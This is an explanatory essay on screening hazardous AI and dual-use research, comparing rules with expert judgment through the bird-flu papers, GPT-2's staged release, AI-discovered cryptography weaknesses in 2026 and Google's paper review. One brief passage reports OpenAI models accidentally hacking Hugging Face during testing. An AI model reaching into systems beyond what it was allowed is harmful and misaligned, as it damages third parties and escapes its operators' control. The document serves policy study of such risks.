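# Expert judgment and written rules in screening risky AI research

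## What gets screened, and what separates a rule from a judgment

Research screening means checking scientific work for the harm it could do, whether before the work begins, while it runs or before its results are released. Universities, funding agencies, journals, conferences and AI companies all do some of it. Their chief concern is dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but whose results could also help someone cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads between mammals can help both vaccine developers and someone who wants to start an epidemic. Institutions can ask experts to judge each project on its merits, or they can write criteria in advance and check projects against them. Most do some of both. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over how much to rely on each, and their arguments apply to research with few changes.

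### The AI research that draws scrutiny

Some AI tools could help a person design a biological or chemical agent. The American research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of them as Red, for high concern, and another 15 as Amber. Several of the Red tools have functions that would also be useful to vaccine designers, such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Candace S.Y. (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk also depends on the user's skill, intent, and access to laboratories and materials. This makes screening harder, because a reviewer who reads a proposal can examine the tool and the team but knows nothing about the people who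 will download the tool later.

Offensive cyber work (building or testing ways to break into computer systems) and code-breaking raise similar worries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

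The two companies made those discoveries while testing unreleased models, so the episode is also an example of research on AI's dangerous capabilities. In this research, people test whether a model can do something harmful, and a positive result may itself be hazardous. The same experiments are a basic tool of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI defend theirs by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A crude screen would flag safety testers long before it flagged anyone with bad intentions.

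### Four points at which someone can intervene

At the proposal stage, a university committee or research manager reads a plan that is still easy to change, but nobody yet knows what the work will find. At the funding stage, an agency can withhold money, which gives it strong leverage over applicants but none over researchers who don't need its money. That gap matters in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for governing data that could train dangerous biological models, notes that significant research on pathogens and biological models happens outside government-supported institutions.

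While the work is under way, supervisors can react to what happens. The Hugging Face intrusion was inadvertent, so a reviewer reading a plan beforehand would have had to guess that it might happen. At publication, reviewers have the result in front of them, but by then the knowledge exists and the remaining decision is who gets it. Anthropic and OpenAI had to make that decision about their cryptographic findings. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods. They cite no written criterion for any of these choices in their statement.

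### Rules, standards and discretion

A *written rule* is a criterion, fixed in advance, that a reviewer can apply without weighing the merits of the case. An example is whether an organism is on a list, and US federal policy on dangerous biology relies on such lists. A *standard* is also a written test, but applying it takes judgment. To apply "substantial risk of significant harm", for example, a reviewer must decide what counts as substantial. Scientists also apply a standard under US dual-use policies when they judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will result in a more infectious pathogen. In *discretionary review*, experts weigh the risks and benefits of each case without a binding formula.

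In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) uses the example of a police officer to explain the difference between a rule and a judgment. If she may ticket only drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour, her job is to measure speeds. She cannot choose the limit or excuse someone who breaks it. If she is told instead to "ensure safe driving," she has to work out what safe driving is. A cadi has even more discretion, as a judge bound by no standard who makes the best decision he can, all things considered.

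Schauer says that people call the officer's second kind of task either "discretion" or the application of "standards". For screening, it helps to distinguish the two. An outsider can show that a panel applying a standard answered its written question wrongly, but it is much harder to show that a panel using discretion made a mistake, because it had no set question to answer.

Schauer also insists that these are points on a continuum, and a single screen can occupy several of them. The RAND index, for example, sorts the tools into colour categories, but an Amber rating calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment, which relies on a reviewer's judgment.

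Whether reviewers use rules or judgment is a separate question from whether anyone has to obey their verdict. People often confuse the two because "rule" sounds binding and "judgment" sounds like advice. A funder's panel can use pure discretion and still make a binding decision to refuse money, and a conference can publish a precise checklist that authors are free to ignore. *Advisory review* ends in a recommendation that someone else may ignore, whether the reviewers reached it by rules or by judgment.

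*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments should regulate the most capable AI systems, treats whether a requirement is binding as a separate question from how specific it is. In its account of legal sources, legislation tends to be abstract, regulation is more specific, and the most specific texts are usually voluntary standards from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. (A "standard" here is a technical specification, and much of it consists of what this section calls rules.) The most rule-like documents are therefore often the ones with the least force. Confusing specificity with force can lead an organisation to make the wrong change. If a panel spots a hazard and an executive overrides it, replacing the panel with a checklist won't help, because the executive can override the checklist too.

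### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes the economic case for choosing one or the other. He distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore usually take more effort to create, since the drafters have to work out the answers in advance. Standards take more effort to use, since everyone who plans an action, and every adjudicator who reviews one, has to work out the answer again.

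Whether a rule or a standard saves a screening office time depends on how many projects it reviews. Suppose a rule takes *R* hours to write and *r* hours to apply to each project, and a standard takes *S* hours to write and *s* hours to apply. The rule takes less time overall once the number of projects exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). To use invented figures, if the rule takes 1,200 hours to write and half an hour to apply, and the standard takes 100 hours to write and six hours to apply, the break-even point is 200 projects. A funder that handles thousands of applications a year far exceeds that number. A laboratory that faces one alarming discovery every few years will never reach it, so spending months drafting a rule would waste its time.

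The projects also have to resemble one another. If each one raises a new problem, the drafters need a new clause for each, and the saving disappears. Rapid change in a field has much the same effect, because the saving depends on how many projects a rule handles before someone must rewrite it.

Kaplow also considers how rules affect behaviour. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to something they are planning. A researcher can check a list before designing an experiment. If the standard is instead "substantial risk of significant harm", a cautious researcher may drop harmless work and a bold one may press on with dangerous work. The weakness of a clear line is that it shows people exactly how far they can go. Schuett and colleagues give the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal as a stark example of a company gaming the rules.

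Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, which answers the common objection that some field of research is too complicated for rules. A rule can run to fifty pages of conditions, so complexity by itself is a reason for a longer rule. It becomes a reason for a standard only when the drafters cannot work out the answers beforehand, or when too few cases will arise to justify the effort.

### Why every rule covers too much and too little

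Another objection to rules comes from Schauer's account, in which a rule is a generalization that stands in for some underlying purpose and never fits it perfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but it admits some reckless seventeen-year-olds and excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds. Even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may give the wrong result in a situation its drafters could not have imagined. A list of dangerous pathogens has the same defect, since it covers harmless work on listed organisms and misses dangerous work on unlisted ones.

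Schauer argues that if reviewers can depart from a rule whenever it gives the wrong answer, it is only a rule of thumb. People are following a rule only if they treat it as a reason for decision even in cases where it fits badly. An institution that wants the benefits of rules (ease of use, predictability, like treatment of like cases) therefore has to accept some decisions it knows are wrong. He allows for a middle course, which he calls rule-sensitive particularism, in which the decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. Many review panels with written guidelines probably work this way, regardless of how their guidelines are worded.

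A departure from a rule can narrow it or broaden it. In Schauer's example of a restaurant with a sign reading "No dogs allowed", admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and excluding bears and pigs broadens it. Schauer warns that narrowing seems the more modest use of authority because of an assumption about which mistakes are worse, and in research screening that assumption is open to dispute. A reviewer who exempts a listed project because it looks harmless risks letting a hazard through, while one who stops an unlisted project risks obstructing good science without written authority. A biosecurity officer and a university dean may well rank those risks differently.

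Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. A written rule moves power from the reviewer to whoever drafted the rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of them knows more and which has less to gain from the decision.

### Rules or principles for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues consider how specific the requirements for frontier AI should be, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the best that exist. They distinguish "rules" from "principles", such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which is a very open standard. In their view, how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the regulated companies' interests match the public's.

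They concluded that governments regulating frontier AI in 2024 should mostly begin with principles, oversee companies closely, build up expertise and move towards rules as good practice emerges. They thought the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, and that safety methods were immature. They also argued that a regulator can more easily assess whether a company's precautions are adequate than write the precautions itself. They admitted that their argument about incentives is less settled, because a company whose interests diverge from the public's may abuse the freedom that a principle allows, but may also comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

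Regulation does not always move from principles to rules. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Different parts of a field can also move separately. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for "more reliable and objective rules" on pathogen data, because the risks there are technical and relatively narrow. That fits the test of Schuett and colleagues, who want each requirement judged separately and think some could already be written as rules.

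Their comparison of the two approaches describes principles as usually neither over- nor under-inclusive, a claim that deserves some suspicion. It is true of the wording, since "safe and secure" covers exactly the systems that are safe and secure, but whoever applies the wording will sometimes be wrong. Replacing a rule with a principle moves the error from the text to the verdicts, where it is harder to see. Under principle-based regulation, the first interpreter is also the regulated company, so an argument for trusting that arrangement is not automatically an argument for trusting an independent panel, or vice versa.

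### Counting the errors

A *false negative* is a hazardous project that the screen lets through, and a *false positive* is a harmless project that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all screened projects that are hazardous.

*Agreement between reviewers* is how often independent reviewers, or repeated runs of one reviewer, reach the same verdict. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high when hazards are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of projects at random will agree about 90% of the time, nearly always because both passed the project. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since a bad rule can produce the same wrong answer every time. When agreement is low, a project's fate depends on who happened to read it, and researchers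 have measured this for some ethics panels.

*Capture* means that a screen comes to serve the interests of those it screens, or of the organisation that runs it. Schuett and colleagues raise this danger for AI regulators, who need the companies' expertise and so have to work closely with them. An interested party can shape a rule during drafting or pressure an expert panel case by case. A slanted rule is at least written down, so critics can read it.

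Suppose 10,000 projects arrive in a year and 50 of them are hazardous, a base rate of 0.5%. An expert panel catches 80% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A written rule catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%. The panel spends two hours on each project, while a clerk applies the rule in six minutes. Every flag, right or wrong, leads to ten hours of further investigation.

| | Expert panel | Written rule |
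|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 40 | 30 |
| Hazards missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 498 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are real hazards | about 7% | about 23% |
| Staff hours | about 25,400 | about 2,300 |

The panel is better at finding hazards, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false because so few projects are hazardous. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,950 harmless projects, or about 498, and correctly flags 80% of the 50 hazardous ones, or 40. If only 5 of the 10,000 projects were hazardous, the panel would raise about 500 false alarms to catch 4 hazards, and investigators might reasonably stop taking its flags seriously.

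The panel would catch ten more hazards a year than the rule, but it would also put about 400 more harmless projects under investigation and take about 23,000 more hours of work. That is some 2,300 hours for each additional hazard caught, more than a year of full-time work for one person. That much work is well worth doing to catch a possible pandemic, but absurd for a minor privacy breach. So nobody can choose between the rule and the panel from their error rates alone, without also judging how bad the harm would be. Real institutions also rarely know their own miss rate, because a hazardous project that slips through looks just like a harmless one until something goes wrong.

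Combining the methods still means trading missed hazards against false alarms. If the panel reads only what the rule has flagged, and the two make their mistakes independently, false alarms fall to about 5, but the screen catches only 24 hazards. If a flag from either one is enough, the screen catches 46 hazards but produces nearly 600 false alarms and takes more work than the panel alone.

If the volume doubles to 20,000 projects with the same base rate, 100 are hazardous. With enough staff, the panel misses 20 hazards and needs about 51,000 hours, while the rule misses 40 and needs about 4,600. The rule's extra 2,300 hours require hiring one or two people. The panel's extra 25,000 require more than a dozen full-time experts, and an institution may be unable to recruit them. If the panel keeps its old staff and gives each project the same care, it can read only half of the projects, so it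 catches 40 of the 100 hazards, while the rule catches 60. The two catch the same number at about 13,300 projects, when the volume has grown by only a third.

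## Findings judged too dangerous to publish: bird flu, GPT-2 and cryptography

When an alarming discovery turns up only once every few years, the staff hours spent reviewing it matter little. Institutions have usually asked a few experts what to do. They did this for two bird flu experiments in 2011, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019, and the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. In each case, a small group with no binding criteria decided how much to make public.

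### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had supported both projects.

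The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security specialists, to read the manuscripts before publication. The board was to assess how much the details could help someone cause harm, and whether the journals should print all, some or none of them. It had no formula for deciding, so it relied on its own judgment, and its advice did not bind either journal.

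In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let someone repeat the work. Members explained in a joint article a few weeks later that a pandemic could do catastrophic harm, and that they could not rule out that the papers would help somebody start one. Only a fairly small number of flu researchers and health officials could put the details to good use, so the board suggested that the government send them the full details privately.

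On 30 March 2012 the board changed its advice. Members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June. The virologist Michael Imperiale, one of the board's first members, noted in the National Academies' workshop record *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that the journals, the authors and the NIH had not heeded the board's initial advice. They did hold the papers back for several months during the debate.

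### Why the board changed its mind

Between the two votes, both authors rewrote their papers, and Fouchier made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to what many people had understood. The board heard new evidence, some in private, that laboratories tracking bird flu could use the mutations as warning signs. In February a World Health Organization panel supported full publication. Officials also failed to find a workable way to send the details only to selected people, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information law. Without one, cutting the details from the papers would have kept them from the health officials who needed them.

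These changes mean the board was not plainly inconsistent about Kawaoka's paper. The board had a different manuscript, better evidence of benefit and fewer options, and every member reached the same conclusion.

The vote on Fouchier's paper, 12 to 6 for publication, is harder to explain. The paper's central mutations and methods were the same as in December. All 18 voting members had the same revised manuscript and had sat through the same meeting, so new information cannot account for the split. Two members picked at random had about a 53% chance of having voted the same way, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A case this hard is unlikely to produce much agreement, but the advice depended heavily on who sat on the board. If four of the twelve had voted the other way, the board would have advised against publication.

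Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, later complained to the NIH that the organisers had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. He said the board had heard too much from people with a stake in the research. In effect, he was alleging capture. Critics could examine the agenda and the list of speakers, but they had no written test to check the decision against.

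Part of a rule existed before the ferret experiments. In 2004 a National Research Council committee listed seven types of "experiments of concern", including work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or changes which species it can infect. Both descriptions fit the ferret experiments, so a clerk with the list could have flagged both projects before they began. The list identified work that needed review but left reviewers to decide what to do about a finished paper. Between 2012 and 2024 the US government wrote a series of biology policies, which *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces to that committee's report.

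The Dutch government applied an existing binding rule. European export law controlled information about making certain listed pathogens, including H5N1, so officials told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. The law exempted "basic scientific research", but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that his work had too practical an aim to qualify. An appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. Officials needed no judgment to check whether H5N1 was on the list, but the courts never settled what the exemption covered, despite years of litigation.

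It is very hard to check whether the board's final advice was right. No known outbreak or attack has come from either paper, but that is weak evidence. If the papers had raised the chance of a deliberate release from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, there would still be a nearly 99% chance of no release in fourteen years. The benefits are easier to examine, since surveillance laboratories can report whether they used the mutations. Even a long record of use would not settle the question, because someone would still have to weigh it against a small and unmeasurable risk of disaster.

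### What journals did afterwards

The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many journals, responded to the controversy by creating a Responsible Publications Committee. The committee picks out papers that raise dual-use concerns, and a diverse group of experts then discusses them in depth. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked some authors to change their manuscripts but had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds.

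A committee might reject no papers because its requested changes removed the danger, because very few dangerous papers arrived, or because reviewers failed to recognise some. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many papers the committee examined and what it asked authors to remove, and someone independent would need to reread a sample of the papers that passed. Without that, nobody can estimate how many dangerous papers the committee let through.

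Imperiale himself doubted that journals are the right place to stop hazardous work. He thought the publication stage was "way too late in the process", and said that most people who do this kind of review don't really know what the concerns are. He also worried that authors might try one journal after another until they found a willing one. A strict journal would then change where a hazardous paper appeared but would not prevent its publication. Other participants wanted the assessment to start earlier, with funders and researchers, before a manuscript existed.

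The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, also screen for dangerous material. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that the servers' review escalates as the apparent risk rises. He added that screeners need "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about." Journals had been screening papers for more than a decade by then, and people with years of experience were still asking for something closer to a written criterion.

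In 2013 two researchers at California's public health department reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work well against it, so after consulting federal officials they published their findings without the genetic sequence, which they meant to release once a treatment was available. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, and the sequence became public. The researchers' fear was mistaken, but it rested on a claim that a laboratory could test, and they had stated a condition for ending the secrecy. The flu board's advice to cut details from the H5N1 papers included neither a testable claim nor a condition for releasing the details.

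### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote a continuation when given the opening of a passage, and it was remarkably fluent for its time. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released only the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

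The company then released larger versions over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Explained its fears and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months |
| May | 355 million | Offered larger versions to partners studying misuse and detection |
| August | 774 million | Published its six-month report and a model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
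| November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model and a program for detecting its output |

A staged release works only if the product has versions that can be released separately. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that for some research products, such as a system for designing biological molecules, the only choices are to give someone access or refuse it. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, so it could release a weaker model and watch what people did with it, but it could not take back any model it had released. As Brase said of research products in general, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control."

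In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored online discussions and found people talking about using the model for spam and phishing, but saw little sign that anyone was building the tools. Research by OpenAI's partners was less reassuring. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detection program recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

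The Cornell scores suggest that releasing the full model added very little danger, since it was barely more convincing than the version already in circulation. The lack of observed misuse is harder to interpret. It might mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, that propagandists had no use for the model, or that they used it where OpenAI wasn't looking.

The feared misuse was possible. In October 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used a version of GPT-2 that the company had already judged safe enough to release. He generated comments with it on a proposed change to a state health insurance programme and submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People he tested did no better than guessing when asked to tell them from human comments. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew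 the comments.

Many researchers objected to the original decision. Anima Anandkumar, then at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and of hurting academics who wanted to study the model. Others suspected a publicity stunt, or a commercial motive for keeping the model private. Critics also argued that anyone with enough money could build a copy, so secrecy would hold back researchers with little money and do little to stop well-funded propagandists. Two recent graduates of Brown University supported that argument in August 2019 by releasing their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

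OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the company was preparing for later models. He expected the technology to be good enough for disinformation within a year or two, and he wanted AI researchers to practise deciding what to release while a mistake would still do little harm. The argument about copying does not fully rebut his reply, because a few months' delay may be useful even if everyone knows it will end. But his reply is also hard to disprove, because OpenAI could say the practice had been worthwhile even if the model proved harmless.

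A rule written in 2018 would probably have used model size as its criterion, since size is easy to measure. The rule would soon have become outdated, because Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion the following year. Kaplow would expect a rule to save no effort in this situation, where cases are few and change is rapid.

OpenAI could still have set conditions for its next step, such as releasing the next larger model after three months unless it found a working spam operation or detectors caught less than 90% of the output. Instead, it published a list of considerations without thresholds, so readers never learned what result would have stopped the release. That makes the experiment hard to judge, even though OpenAI documented it far more fully than the flu board documented its votes.

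### Two cryptographic discoveries, handled differently

By late 2026, AI models were finding new results in cryptography. The public heard about two sets of these results within a week of each other, one that Anthropic published and one that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld.

The published results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several members of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members, mostly academics, advise on how to disclose a break and tell the people affected. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on 30 November, CIRG reported that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions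 of the standards. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The attack matters because it shows that security grows more slowly than expected as one part of the design gets bigger, and the group thought improvements to the attack were likely. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum standards.

Even this result was hard to keep quiet for two weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that one of the cryptographers who knew about it posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that lets the author prove later that he knew the text without revealing it now. It can't be reversed, but anyone can test guesses against it, and another user found the title with the help of two AI models. Gagliardoni (2026), in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger*, criticised the colleagues whose hints had fed weeks of rumours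 about broken encryption. Once the paper was out, cryptographers could at least read it and argue about its contents.

The withheld findings concern cryptography in use today. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They kept their methods secret, declined to give exact dates of discovery, and named no algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted that outsiders could not tell whether the findings cracked the affected systems or only weakened some assumptions behind them.

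The companies' account of consulting the US government also leaves unclear who made the final decision. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understood that the experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian cryptography standards, posted one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings.

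### A week of mixed messages

The public first heard about the withheld findings from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes. On 2 December the agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it and two other government offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported both messages. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

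Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave a more alarming warning. In a post reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key cryptography on the internet. According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear.

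British officials confirmed more than American officials had. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use but posed no immediate threat. By Saturday bitcoin had fallen sharply, and a US official was assuring reporters that "Bank accounts are not being drained" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

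Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their calm was reasonable, but readers could learn little about the findings from it, because the companies and the government were keeping any such evidence secret.

Some cryptographers tried to work out the secret discovery from the NSA's advice. On the day of the warning, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the discovery had probably broken or seriously weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used to secure web connections. The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA, and it accepted both RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. It had also dropped its usual objection to a widely available hybrid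 of old and new methods, which suggested that it was in a hurry. He inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned a major advance in quantum hardware.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, also read the advice as implying a break in elliptic curves. Soghoian reports that Schneier later heard from a source he trusted that P-256, the most common 256-bit curve in government standards, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word more loosely than other people. The NSA had already left P-256 off its approved list for years, which weakens the inference, because part of what looked like a clue may have been standing policy.

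If Valsorda was right, a foreign intelligence agency could have reached the same conclusion from the same document. Secrecy would then have hidden how the attack worked, but not which algorithm was weak. The NSA probably could not have avoided this, because defenders cannot replace a weak algorithm until someone tells them which one it is. People without Valsorda's training had only rumours to go on. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed, expensive upgrade that could take important systems offline.

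It is not clear that these findings could have been released the way the lattice attack was. Publishing that attack endangered nobody because nobody could run it, but a practical attack on current systems could expose messages and payments before their owners had time to switch. The companies may well have been right to withhold the method. Their decision not to name any algorithms is harder to assess, because its benefit depends on how much the NSA's advice had already revealed.

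### What a rule for cryptography could have covered

Anthropic and OpenAI were deliberately testing their models' cryptographic skills, so they could expect a model to find a flaw eventually and could have prepared for it. Software security already has written rules for such discoveries. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a bug before publishing the details. The rule works because bugs are plentiful and broadly similar, and one company can usually fix them. But no single company is responsible for fixing a flaw in the mathematics of a shared standard, and replacing the standard can take years.

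The US government also has a written procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it knows about. Soghoian argues that it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also suggests that the NSA may already have known of the weaknesses and exploited them, though only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. An agency that breaks codes benefits when others keep using weak ones, so its advice on timing deserves more scrutiny than an independent panel's.

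An older proposal tried to address that conflict of interest. In the late 1970s academics began publishing strong new codes, and the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt them or learn from them. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought together the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members were mostly academics but included the NSA's top lawyer. In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The NSA would answer promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to follow the resulting advice.

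One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He argued that the agency had not shown that restraint was needed, and that it would weaken research that private security depended on. In 1978 the government had placed a secrecy order on one of his patent applications, then lifted it after protests.

The 1981 scheme let the NSA judge what was dangerous, but its written procedure specified who would see a paper, what explanation the author could expect, and where to take a disagreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government could have agreed on a similar procedure before December 2026 without predicting any discoveries. It might have named the people to notify, involved NIST, and set a date for reviewing whether the secrecy was still justified.

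It would have needed a different kind of appeal. The study group assumed that authors would want to publish and the government would want to stop them, so it gave authors a way to appeal. In December 2026 the authors were content to keep quiet. The users of the affected systems were the ones with a grievance, and an appeals panel would have had to let someone argue for them. The CIRG might have filled part of that role. It had asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent, but its members could only advise.

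Outsiders have a better chance of checking this decision than the one about bird flu, because mathematicians can fully test a mathematical attack once they see it. After most systems have switched, the companies could publish the findings, and anyone could work out what the attack would have cost to run in December 2026. They would also need the dates of discovery to tell how long the public had gone unwarned. If the companies posted hashes (digital fingerprints) of their dated internal reports now, with long random numbers added to prevent guessing, they could later prove that they had not altered the reports. Even then, outsiders might never learn whether an enemy had found the same weakness independently.

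The NSA may soon replace some of this discretion with rules. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' research into AI-powered cryptography. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that researchers might need security clearances and that the NSA might see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused such work.

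A compulsory first look would give the agency access that the study group had offered only by consent. Anthropic and OpenAI had already argued against slowing the research, saying that "American labs are not the only research labs." They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her point. It also makes the question of when secrecy should end more urgent, because each month of silence gives a third team time to find the weaknesses too.

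## Publication review inside AI companies

The flu board could only advise *Science* and *Nature*, but an AI company's review of its own researchers' papers is binding, because researchers can lose their jobs if they publish without permission. Few of these papers could endanger anyone, and reviewers also check for trade secrets, legal risk, weak scholarship and potential embarrassment. The occasional hazardous finding goes through the same review.

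### How a paper gets out

Google's process is the best documented, largely because several of its researchers fell out with the company over it. In 2020, papers with a Google author needed approval before publication. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, described the process in an email quoted by the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. A "cross functional team" reviewed papers and could reject them for poor scholarship as well as for leaking secrets.

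Dean said that authors had to allow two weeks for internal review. But Vice reported that a staff group, Google Walkout for Real Change, had data showing that most reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% took place after it. When staff break a rule this often without consequences, managers can enforce it only against a paper they dislike.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, submitted a paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and got approval the next day. It surveyed the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Weeks later, a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. He objected that it described the environmental impact of large models but ignored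 later gains in efficiency, and raised the problem of bias but ignored recent work on reducing it.

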